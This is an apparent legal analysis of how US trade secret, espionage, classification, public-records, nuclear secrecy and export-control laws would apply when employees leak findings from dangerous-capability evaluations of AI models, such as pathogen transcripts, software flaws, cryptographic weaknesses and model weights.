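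A trick that only defeats one company's safeguards has less value to competitors, who cannot build anything with it. It may still have a market, because some developers pay rewards for reports of such tricks and criminals sell access to models whose safeguards they have bypassed.

Software vulnerabilities found by a model have the most obvious market. Software makers pay for reports of them, security companies can use them to protect clients, and brokers resell them to governments. The price collapses once the maker fixes the flaw, so the value comes from secrecy. A developer that reports every flaw for free can still rely on what others would have paid, because the statute covers potential value.

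The defence would do better to argue that other people could readily find the same flaw. If a model found it in an hour and thousands of customers can use that model, a court might well decide that the flaw was readily ascertainable, even if no human had noticed it in twenty years. This argument will apply to more flaws as models improve and more people have access to them. It is much weaker if only an unreleased model, or one without its safeguards, can find the flaw.

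A working procedure for producing a pathogen is the hardest kind of finding to protect. Some steps may have lawful uses. For example, a way of growing a virus in larger quantities could help a vaccine manufacturer, and a court could find economic value in that step without considering weapons. A step that only makes the pathogen deadlier has no such buyer, because any terrorists who wanted it would use it to kill people rather than to earn money.

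A judge may hesitate to value the procedure by the money an extortionist could make with it, because the Supreme Court has described trade secret law as a way to maintain standards of commercial ethics and encourage invention. The Second Circuit accepted a black market as evidence of value in *Agrawal*, but it was applying the stolen goods law, and the buyers were financial firms that wanted a trading system.

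The developer has a better argument if it uses hazardous transcripts to build safeguards. Companies train filters to recognise dangerous requests, and experts have to write or check many of the examples. A rival that took a large collection of transcripts would save that expense. The trial judge in *Public Citizen* made a similar point about the lens makers, whose competitors would have benefited from costly testing for free. The argument is weaker for a single procedure, which would hardly improve a filter, so an evaluator could have a trade secret in a large collection of transcripts but not in the most dangerous transcript taken alone.

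Negative results can also be trade secrets, because a competitor that knows what failed does not have to pay to try it. The official comment to the uniform law, which the Ninth Circuit quoted in *Wollersheim*, includes information with "commercial value from a negative viewpoint". For example, a developer's finding that an expensive training method does not remove a model's knowledge of pathogens would save a rival money. A finding that the model cannot help anyone make a weapon is different, because the developer benefits from publishing it and it is hard to see what a competitor could do with it.

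### Who owns an evaluator's findings

Section 1839(4) defines the owner of a trade secret as the person or organisation that has rightful title to it or a licence in it. The definition does not settle who has title when an outside evaluator tests a developer's model. The evaluator has a good claim to the questions it wrote, and the developer has a good claim to facts about the model that it disclosed in confidence. A transcript combines both kinds of material, since the evaluator wrote the prompts and the developer's model produced the answers.

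Employers normally own the confidential information that employees produce in the jobs they were hired to do, so the person who ran a test will rarely own its results. The employee who leaked the evaluator's transcripts therefore could not defend the leak by claiming the transcripts as their own work.

The developer and the evaluator can settle ownership of the findings between themselves by contract. The contract might give the developer title to the results and the evaluator a licence to use them, which would make both owners under the federal definition. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes giving evaluators deep access to a developer's staff and systems, recommends an agreement on access, information handling, evaluator independence and legal protections. It does not list ownership of the findings separately, though the terms on information handling could cover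 it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the terms of real contracts are not disclosed, so outsiders usually can't check what they provide.

A contract can decide who owns a trade secret, but it can't turn other information into one. If a pathogen procedure has no economic value, calling it the developer's trade secret does not give it any. The developer can still sue for breach of contract if the evaluator breaks a promise to keep the procedure secret. However, damages normally compensate the party who received the promise, so the developer might recover very little for a leak that mainly endangered strangers.

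Non-profit evaluators may find it harder to show economic value. *Netcom* confirms that non-profits can own trade secrets, such as lists of prospective donors. But in *Washington Research Project v. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that the research designs of non-commercial scientists were not trade secrets, though it acknowledged that a scientist doing research for profit might have a commercial interest in a design. A charity that tests models for free looks more like those scientists than like the Church, which covered its expenses with income from its texts.

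The charity's lack of profit should not decide whether its material qualifies as a trade secret, because the statutory definition depends on what another person could gain. A developer could profit from the charity's private test set as easily as from a company's. But the charity might not want to argue that a pathogen transcript has commercial value. The Ninth Circuit said in *Wollersheim* that claiming a competitive advantage from its scriptures would "raise grave doubts" about the Church's status as a religion and a non-profit.

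### The evaluator's leak under section 1832

Even if the leaked transcripts are trade secrets, a prosecutor must prove the remaining elements of section 1832. The link to commerce should be easy to prove, because the statute requires only that the secret be "related to" a product or service. The transcripts relate to a model that the developer sells, or uses to provide what it sells, and to the testing service if the evaluator charges for its work. Even a pathogen procedure is a record of what the model can do, though a defence lawyer might argue that it relates to no product.

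Injury to the owner is also easy to prove, because the statute does not limit it to a loss of competitive advantage. A developer whose customers leave is injured, and so is an evaluator that developers no longer trust. Embarrassment can therefore satisfy the injury requirement, although it does not give the information economic value.

Whether the employee intended an economic benefit depends on what they did with the material. An employee who sells a software vulnerability to a broker intends to profit. An employee who gives a developer the private test set so that its next model will score better also intends an economic benefit, because the developer will gain even if the employee receives nothing. An employee who posts a pathogen transcript to show that the model's developer misled the public probably does not intend one.

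Section 1832 probably also would not apply to an employee who gives the pathogen procedure, free of charge, to people who want to use it to kill, because nobody involved expects to make money. This is odd, since the statute allows ten years in prison for selling a software flaw. Other criminal laws would apply to someone who knowingly helped an attack.

If the employee sells the pathogen procedure, the payment is the intended benefit. The case would then depend on whether the procedure was a trade secret, and charging an attempt might not avoid that question. Under *Hsu*, prosecutors can convict someone of an attempt if they were mistaken about the facts, such as a buyer who thinks a fake file contains a valuable process. They might also be able to convict an employee who wrongly believed a drug company could use the procedure. It is unclear whether they could convict one who understood what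 the procedure could be used for and was wrong only in thinking that trade secret law protected it.

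## The Espionage Act, classification and findings held by government

Trade secret law protects a procedure for making a pathogen only if somebody could profit from it. The Espionage Act of 1917 has no such requirement, because Congress wrote it to protect military secrets regardless of their commercial value. But courts have mostly limited the Act to information that the government keeps secret, and private companies produce most findings about dangerous models. An employee who leaks a transcript could therefore face ten years in prison or no espionage charge, depending on the government's connection to the transcript.

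### What the Act forbids

Section 793 of the U.S. criminal code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, protects information "relating to the national defense", usually called national defense information. A person commits an offence by copying or obtaining such information while intending, or having reason to believe, that it will injure the United States or help any foreign nation. Subsections (d) and (e) forbid wilfully giving it to someone "not entitled to receive it". Subsection (d) applies to people who hold the information lawfully, such as employees, and subsection (e) to people who do not, such as hackers. The recipient can be an American, and the person who passes the information on need not work for the government.

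The mental element in these two subsections depends on the form of the leak. Wilfulness is enough when someone hands over a document, but a person who passes on information in another form, for example by describing a test result from memory, must also have reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

Section 793(f) punishes carelessness, which is unusual for so serious a crime. It applies to people entrusted with national defense information who lose it through gross negligence, or who know that someone has stolen it and don't promptly tell their superiors. Every offence in section 793 carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

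Section 794 covers people who pass national defense information to a foreign government or its representatives, with the same intent or reason to believe. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment, or death in a few situations, including when the offence directly concerned "cryptographic information".

Section 798 is narrower and easier to apply. It protects classified information about codes, cryptographic systems and the interception of foreign communications. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant knowingly and wilfully disclosed the information to an unauthorised person, but not that the defendant expected any harm. The section defines classified information as anything that an American agency has specifically designated for restricted distribution for national security reasons. The maximum sentence is again ten years. In *New York Times v United States*, the 1971 Pentagon Papers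 case, Justice Byron White called the section's language precise and said he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions under it.

### Why courts ask who kept the secret

The Act doesn't define "national defense", so the leading definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Gorin, a Soviet agent, had paid a civilian investigator, Salich, for the contents of more than fifty naval intelligence reports, mostly about Japanese activities on the west coast. The two men argued that the Act protected only the ships, forts and other places it listed, and that any wider reading would be unconstitutionally vague.

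The Court disagreed and accepted the government's view that national defense means "the military and naval establishments and the related activities of national preparedness". It did not find this definition too vague, because the defendant must have acted in bad faith. It left juries to decide whether a particular document qualified. It also remarked that nobody could reasonably intend to help a foreign government by passing on reports that the military had already published.

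Many capability findings would meet this definition if nothing more were required. A country preparing for a biological attack, or an attack on its military networks, would want to know that a model can help with one.

In *United States v. Heine* (1945), Judge Learned Hand explained why information must be more than useful in war to count as related to the national defense. Every part of the economy matters in a modern war, he wrote, including steel output, crop yields and medical schools. If information about all of these related to the national defense, it would be a crime to send a railway map to someone in Britain.

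Heine, a naturalised American born in Germany, had sent Volkswagen reports on American aircraft production. He took his facts from magazines, catalogues, manufacturers' letters, conversations with factory workers and exhibits at the New York World's Fair, and posted the reports to addresses in New York and Lima to hide their destination. The appeals court agreed that a jury could find he was working for the German government, and upheld his conviction for failing to register as its agent. But it overturned the espionage conviction because anyone could lawfully have collected the same facts, and no public authority had suggested that the manufacturers withhold them. Judge Hand thought the armed services must be trusted to decide what may circulate, and that they consent to the spread of whatever they do not try to suppress.

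By the time of *United States v. Morison* (1988), judges had turned these limits into instructions for juries. Samuel Morison, a navy intelligence analyst, had sent secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to a British magazine. The judge told the jury that prosecutors had to prove that disclosure could damage the United States or be useful to an enemy, and that the photographs were "closely held", meaning that they were neither public nor available to the public. The Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction and rejected Morison's argument that section 793 applies only to spies. Under that ruling, a person can violate the section by giving secrets to a journalist.

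Prosecutors charged Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, two lobbyists for a pro-Israel group, under the Espionage Act, alleging that they had obtained secrets from officials and passed them to colleagues, journalists and foreign diplomats. The two men had never worked for the government and held no security clearance. In August 2006 Judge T. S. Ellis refused to dismiss the case. Secrecy News' *Recipients of "Leaks" May Be Prosecuted, Court Rules* (2006) called the decision a "momentous expansion" of the government's authority because it confirmed that private citizens can be guilty under the Act.

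Ellis also made such cases harder to win. The Knight Institute's *District Ct. Op., United States v. Rosen et al* (2006) explains that he rejected a vagueness challenge to the Act partly because a defendant must act wilfully. A later opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *United States of America v. Steven J. Rosen and Keith Weissman*, distinguished classified information from national defense information. A classification stamp is evidence that information relates to the national defense, but the jury may decide that the information doesn't.

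The instruction in *Morison* required the photographs to be closely held, and because they belonged to the navy, there was no question about who had to hold them. Ellis's test required the information to be closely held "by the government". Under that wording, a developer's own secrecy, however strict, doesn't make a transcript national defense information.

The *Rosen* case also shows how hard it can be to try someone over a secret without revealing it. Prosecutors proposed that the judge, jury and lawyers see the classified evidence while the public saw edited documents and heard static in place of parts of the recordings. Ellis refused, holding that the public must see the same version of the evidence as the jury. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets prosecutors substitute a summary for a secret document only if the defence can argue its case substantially as well with the summary.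 If no fair substitute exists and the government will not release the document, the judge can dismiss the charges. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009.

In a trial over a pathogen transcript, a summary might be enough if both sides agreed on what the transcript contained. But if the defence argued that the procedure didn't work and so couldn't harm anyone, its experts would need to discuss the details.

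### What the government can classify

Classification is the government's system for restricting access to its secrets. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, contains the general rules, and no president appears to have replaced it. A separate statute covers atomic secrets.

An authorised official can classify information under the order only if the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls it. The information must also fall within a listed subject, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could be expected to cause. The listed subjects include weapons of mass destruction, cryptology, and weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. Many capability findings would fit one of these subjects, so the usual obstacle to classifying them is that the government doesn't own or control them.

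The order sets rules for officials but doesn't make leaking a crime, so prosecutors still have to use a statute such as section 793 or 798.

### One finding in three places

Suppose a model, tested without its safeguards, writes a procedure that would make a known virus spread more easily. The developer's staff save the transcript, and an employee later gives it to someone outside the company.

In the simplest version, the developer ran the test on its own initiative and has told nobody. The government has no connection with the transcript, so no official can classify it. A charge under section 793 would probably fail too. The prosecutor could argue that the procedure bears on the country's preparedness for biological attack, and that *Heine* concerned facts anyone could collect, whereas the developer kept this transcript secret. But Hand reasoned that the government must take some step to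 withhold the information, and here it has taken none. The words "not entitled to receive it" cause another difficulty. Classification rules determine who is entitled to receive government secrets, but the only comparable rule for a private company's transcript is the company's own policy, and it would be strange for a company to define a federal crime.

The result changes if the developer runs the same test under a contract with, say, the Defense Department. The transcript is then produced for the government, so an official can classify it. The staff would normally need clearances and would sign agreements explaining their duties, which would make it easy to prove that a leak was wilful.

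Courts have applied the Act to employees of private contractors. Sahag Dedeyan, a mathematician at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory that did defence work, took home a secret study, and a relative who worked for Soviet intelligence photographed it. The Fourth Circuit upheld his conviction under subsection (f) for failing to report what had happened (*United States of America, Appellee, v. Sahag K. Dedeyan, Appellant*, 1978). An outside evaluator that tests models for an agency is in much the same position as that laboratory. An employee who leaks its classified transcripts could be guilty under subsection (d), and a manager who discovers the leak and doesn't report it could be guilty under subsection (f).

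A government contract alone does not make the transcript closely held if the agency leaves it unclassified and puts no limit on who may read it.

The hardest case arises when the developer runs the test privately and then reports the result to an agency. The agency controls its own copy and can classify it, so an official who leaked that copy could be guilty under section 793. The developer still has the original. Under federal security rules for cleared contractors, information a contractor develops outside a classified contract is eligible for classification only if it incorporates classified material the contractor already had, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. Sending an agency a report meets neither condition.

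If the employee leaks the developer's original, the prosecutor would argue that the government was closely holding the same information. The defence would answer that the government could not have been holding it closely, because the developer could have published the transcript the next day without anyone's permission. The defence seems right if the developer merely sent in a report. Its argument is weaker if officials asked the developer to keep the result secret, because the acquittal in *Heine* rested partly on the fact that officials had made no such request. It is weaker still if the developer agreed in writing and told the employee about the agreement. No court appears to have decided a case like this.

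Whether the Espionage Act covers model weights also depends partly on whether the government closely holds them. A commercial model that a developer sells to the public would be hard to describe as closely held, even if the armed forces use it. A version that the developer trained for an agency on classified data could qualify. If a foreign intruder took those weights, prosecutors could bring economic espionage and hacking charges, and also charges under the Espionage Act, which would not require them to put a price on the weights.

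### The federal framework for testing frontier models

Since the summer of 2026, the federal government has had a procedure that could turn many more capability findings into government information. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

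Participation is voluntary, and the order says nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't call for tests of biological capability, so it doesn't cover findings about pathogens.

The order contains little about the confidentiality of results. When the government accesses a model, "appropriate" requirements must cover confidentiality, computer security, the risk from insiders, intellectual property, and how officials may use and disclose what they receive. This wording seems mainly intended to reassure developers that officials will protect their models, but it doesn't specify who owes secrecy to whom. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does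 not specify who owns an assessment or whether a developer may publish its own score. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose results leaked from an agency could not sue under it.

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported two days later that officials had classified the benchmarks and thresholds. The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House would not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, observed that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI even though many of its details were confidential. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework.

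Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the records and soon received 132 pages from the White House science office. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the pages as almost completely redacted. They showed little more than that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

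Leaking the classified part would carry more legal risk than leaking the unclassified part. A threshold that the National Security Agency has classified is probably closely held, and an enemy could use it to judge which models worry American officials, so a leaker would be at serious risk under section 793. The lack of a classification marking on the other part doesn't settle whether section 793 covers it, since Ellis held only that classified information and national defense information can differ. But it would be hard to convince a jury that a document could damage national security when the officials who wrote it had decided not to classify it.

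The framework also affects employees worried about a model's dangers. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its model can break into hospital networks, and the National Security Agency reaches the same conclusion with its classified benchmark. An employee who gives a journalist the developer's results probably does not violate the Espionage Act, but one with a clearance who gives the journalist the agency's assessment probably does, even though both documents describe the same danger. An employee who has read both would have to avoid revealing anything that came only from the agency.

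Specialists have criticised the arrangement for other reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. Their staff would do this work for the government, so the Espionage Act could apply to them as it did to Dedeyan.

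### Federal employees and public records

Unclassified findings that a developer gives to an agency also have some protection. Section 1905 of the criminal code, often called the Trade Secrets Act, punishes federal employees who disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. The maximum prison sentence is one year, and a convicted employee loses their job.

Section 1905 covers more than trade secrets. It applies to information that a federal employee learns through official work and that relates to, among other things, a company's "trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". A transcript from a developer's model arguably relates to the company's processes even if nobody could sell it. The prosecutor need not show that the employee wanted anyone to profit, but in *United States v. Wallington* (1989) the Fifth Circuit required proof that the employee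 at least knew the information was confidential, meaning that a law, regulation or official policy forbade its disclosure.

Section 1905 has two large gaps. With a few exceptions, it doesn't cover contractors, so it would not normally apply to an outside evaluator hired by an agency. It also doesn't give the company a claim for damages. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company can't sue under the section, though it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing records the section protects.

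Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request an agency's records, and the agency must hand them over unless an exemption applies. A private developer's files are not agency records, but a report the developer sends to an agency normally becomes one.

The first exemption in the Freedom of Information Act covers properly classified information, so it would protect a classified pathogen transcript. The fourth covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. A test score will seldom be a trade secret under this exemption. Courts have denied that status to general information about a product's performance, according to a 2009 Department of Justice guide. A score that a developer keeps private may still be confidential commercial information, in which case section 1905 generally forbids the agency to release it voluntarily.

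A finding with no commercial use is less protected from disclosure. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), a group wanted records about the companies that supplied a drug for federal executions. The D.C. Circuit held that information isn't commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences. By that reasoning, a developer can't keep a pathogen transcript from the public just by showing that its release would drive away customers.

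Danger alone doesn't exempt a record from disclosure either. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a resident of Washington State requested data and maps about explosives at a nearby naval base. The Navy withheld them under an exemption for internal personnel rules because it feared that someone could use them to cause a disaster. The Supreme Court held that the exemption did not apply, and noted that the government could classify such information or ask Congress for a new exemption. An agency that receives a dangerous transcript therefore has a good reason to classify it quickly. But classifying it also exposes officials who leak it to prosecution under the Espionage Act, even if they believe the public ought to know.

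### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, two developers announced findings that test most of these rules. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and restricting access to the findings. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

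The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked the companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

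Suppose an employee of one of the companies now posts the method online without being paid, because they believe everyone should be able to check the security of their own systems.

Section 798 seems the obvious charge because it concerns cryptography and does not require an intent to cause harm, but two of its requirements could be hard to meet. The prosecutor would first have to show that an agency had designated the information for restricted distribution before the leak. Nobody has said publicly that an agency did so, and a request to pause research is not clearly a designation. The cryptographic system must also be one "of the United States or any foreign government". The defence would say that an algorithm that millions of people use to shop online belongs to no government. The prosecutor could reply that federal agencies use many of the same algorithms and adopted some of them as official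 standards.

If an agency did designate the findings, the text of section 798 would favour the prosecutor. Its definition of classified information does not mention Executive Order 13526 or require that the government own the information. In *United States v. Boyce* (1979), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a defence contractor's employee in California who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union. The court said that under section 798 "the propriety of the classification is irrelevant". A prosecutor could therefore argue that an agency's designation is enough, even if the information is a private company's mathematics.

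That argument probably goes too far. Boyce's secrets came from government projects, so the court did not have to consider whether an agency can classify something it has no power over. If agencies could do that, they could make it a crime for mathematicians to publish their own theorems. A court would have strong reasons, including freedom of speech and the rule of lenity, to hold that a designation counts only if the agency had authority to make it. The government would have a stronger case for details that its own staff had added, such as which military systems use the weak algorithms.

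Section 793(d) doesn't depend on a designation. A method of breaking encryption that protects military communications relates to the national defense on any definition, and its release could plainly be useful to an enemy. The parties would dispute whether the government closely held it. Unlike the aircraft makers in *Heine*, the companies have gone to the government first, and officials have reportedly asked them to confine the work to a small group. An employee who knew about that request and disclosed the method would be at real risk. The defence would still argue that the companies made the discovery themselves and, as far as outsiders know, remained free to publish it. It would also ask what rule made the public "not entitled" to learn about a weakness in its own encryption. This charge seems stronger than one under section 798 unless an agency has validly classified the findings, but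 a conviction would be far from certain.

If the employee had posted the method before either company told the government, *Heine* would probably have been a complete defense to an espionage charge. Prosecutors would have had to rely on other laws, such as California's ban on copying data without permission. Section 1832 would not fit well, because the employee did not intend anyone in particular to profit.

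An employee who secretly sold the method to a foreign intelligence service would face much greater legal risk. Prosecutors could charge economic espionage, since a way to break widely used encryption is valuable to people who don't know it. They could also try section 794, which allows life imprisonment and, because the information is cryptographic, even the death penalty. But section 794 covers only national defense information, so prosecutors would face the same argument about who kept the secret.

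A National Security Agency official who leaked the companies' report would be the easiest person to prosecute. Section 1905 would apply if the official knew the report was confidential. If the agency had classified its copy, prosecutors could also bring charges under section 793, and probably section 798.

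## Secrecy rules written for hazardous information in private hands

The Espionage Act probably does not cover a dangerous transcript that a company produced on its own and never showed to the government. A few other laws restrict information in private hands because of the harm it could do, but most concern nuclear material, transport or patents, and none was written for AI. Export controls are much broader, and for almost two years they included, at least on paper, a rule about the weights of closed models.

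### Nuclear weapons information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which the 1954 Act that replaced it kept in revised form. Restricted Data covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Data that meet this definition are secret from the moment they exist, no matter who owns them and even if no official has seen them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "classified at birth".

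Someone who discloses Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. If the person only had reason to believe the data would be used that way, the maximum is ten years. Government employees, contractors and licensees commit a lesser offence, punishable only by a fine, if they knowingly disclose the data to anyone unauthorised. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

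The Department of Energy has rarely applied the category to private research. In 2001 it classified parts of a laser method developed by Silex, an Australian company, for enriching uranium. This appears to be the only time the department has publicly declared privately generated information to be Restricted Data.

### The Progressive case

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued to stop publication. In a brief quoted in a New York Law Journal column, it argued that the information would still be secret even if some of it was Morland's "original work product". Congress had wanted officials to have time to assess such information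 before anyone disclosed it.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He doubted that a reader could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might help another country develop one sooner. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were historical documents, and noted that here a specific statute allowed the government to seek an injunction. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, he saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details for an informed debate.

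The magazine soon asked Warren to reconsider, arguing that "the secret is out". According to the second opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, the defendants said that the article's three key concepts (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already public. Warren kept the injunction in place. In September, while an appeal was pending, a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

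No appeals court ever decided whether the Constitution allows the government to treat a private person's own ideas as secret from the moment they arise. The case also shows that an injunction can do little once several people know a secret.

### When an evaluation produces weapons data

A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon could create Restricted Data. If the model writes down a correct design detail that is still secret, the transcript is data about weapon design, and the Atomic Energy Act doesn't require a human author. The developer may not realise that it holds such data, because its staff can't check the answer without knowing the secret. Anthropic has therefore tested its models with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal and has experts with security clearances who can judge the answers.

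An evaluator's employee who leaked such a transcript could face a long prison sentence, even if the transcript had no commercial value and the government had never seen it. A transcript from the same round of tests that dealt with a pathogen would have no such protection, although it might be more useful to a small group of terrorists, who would find it very hard to obtain plutonium.

Restricted Data is less likely to cover weights. The disclosure offence covers any document, "model" or information that incorporates Restricted Data, though in 1954 the word "model" meant a physical one. A prosecutor could argue that weights capable of producing a secret design incorporate that design. But then a developer could commit a crime by sending its own weights to a cloud company, and a court would be reluctant to accept this if the developer had trained the model only on public physics. The argument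 is much stronger if a weapons laboratory trained the model on secret designs.

### Reactors, airports, infrastructure and patents

Four other categories can restrict information without proof that it has commercial value.

| Category | What it covers | Who can be punished | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Information | Detailed, unclassified security measures for nuclear plants and materials | Anyone who holds it, with or without a nuclear licence | Two years in prison for a wilful violation, or 20 with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation; also civil fines |
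| Sensitive Security Information | Information from transport security work, if its release would harm transport security | Airports, airlines, ports, ship operators, and their staff and contractors | Civil fines |
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information | Information about the security of critical infrastructure that its holder volunteers to the Department of Homeland Security | Federal officers and employees | One year in prison and loss of the job |
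| Invention secrecy orders | Inventions in patent applications whose disclosure would harm national security | Anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention | Two years in prison |

Safeguards Information is probably the best existing model for a law on dangerous-capability evaluation results. Private companies produce much of it, and their employees must protect it whether or not a competitor would want it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can restrict this information only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to make theft or sabotage significantly more likely, and the restrictions must be the minimum needed.

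Safeguards Information covers the security of particular nuclear sites and materials, so it does not include a general finding that a model is good at planning sabotage. But if an evaluator and a power company tested whether a model could find a way past a reactor's guards and alarms, a transcript describing the real defences would probably qualify, and the evaluator's staff would have to protect it.

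A similar test of airport screening could produce Sensitive Security Information if a federal department funded or directed it. The rules apply mainly to the transport industry and to federally backed research, so they would probably not cover a developer that found on its own that its model could suggest ways to get a weapon past a scanner.

The rules on Protected Critical Infrastructure Information would suit a developer whose model has found a flaw in the software that runs a power grid. If the developer sends the finding to the government and asks for protection, officials may not release it under the Freedom of Information Act. An official who leaked the government's copy would face a criminal penalty, but the penalty doesn't apply to the developer's own staff, so an engineer who leaked the company's original report would not break this law.

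Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can inspect patent applications. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. It can do this even if the government has no stake in the invention, and it can renew the order every year. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device, but the government withdrew the order after public protests.

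A new way to break encryption or grow a virus might be patentable, so a capability finding could in principle come under a secrecy order. But a company that wants to hide a dangerous finding has no reason to apply for a patent on it. Weights are even less likely to be covered by one, since developers don't describe them in patent applications.

### Dangerous biology without a secrecy category

Congress has not created an equivalent of Restricted Data for pathogens. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of two studies in which researchers made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board had no power to compel them. It changed its advice after seeing revised papers, and the journals published the studies in 2012.

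Section 842(p) of the criminal code punishes people who distribute information about making weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, with up to 20 years in prison. The distributor must intend the information to be used for a violent federal crime, or give it to someone they know intends such a crime. An evaluator's employee who gives a pathogen procedure to people they know plan to kill with it is guilty, even though nobody expects to profit and trade secret law would not apply. An employee who posts the same procedure publicly to prove that a developer misled the public probably lacks the required intent or knowledge, even though people planning to kill could read the post too.

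### Showing technology to a foreigner

Export control law applies to the owners of information as well as to people who steal it. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send listed technology abroad. Someone who wilfully sends it without one can go to prison for up to 20 years, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show that the technology was secret or worth anything.

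The regulations also treat revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. This is called a deemed export, and the regulations forbid it without any licence it needs. Letting a foreign colleague read a file on a screen can count as one. Permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose.

Such rules can apply even when nothing has been stolen, as the case of John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, shows. Roth was developing plasma devices for the US Air Force to help control a military drone. He had every right to use the project's technical data himself, but he gave two graduate students, from China and Iran, access to it and took some of it on a trip to China. A jury convicted him under the parallel law on military exports, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The Sixth Circuit upheld the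 conviction in 2011.

Some capability findings are already subject to export controls. The Commerce Department's list includes technology for producing many dangerous pathogens and toxins, so exporting an unpublished transcript with a working procedure for growing one could require a licence. An evaluator's employee who knew this and emailed the transcript to a friend in London could be guilty of an export offence, even if the transcript was not a trade secret. The list also covers some technology for developing "intrusion software", with an exemption for people who share vulnerabilities to get them fixed. A bare test score is probably not controlled, since nobody could produce a pathogen or a hacking tool from it.

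The controls don't apply to most published information. The regulations treat technology as published once it is available to the public without restriction, including on an open website, and do not expressly require the owner's consent. This could help an ideological leaker who posts weights for everyone more than an engineer who shows them to one foreign colleague. A prosecutor might argue that uploading the weights to a foreign server was an export that came before publication. The defence would answer that the exemption would mean little if publishing were itself the crime.

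*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that once weights are public, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

### The control on closed weights, 2025–2026

In January 2025 the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, added model weights to the export control list for the first time. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

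The entry had large exceptions. It excluded open weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. A closed model could therefore stop being controlled when someone released a more powerful open model, however dangerous the closed one still was. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also export weights without an individual licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

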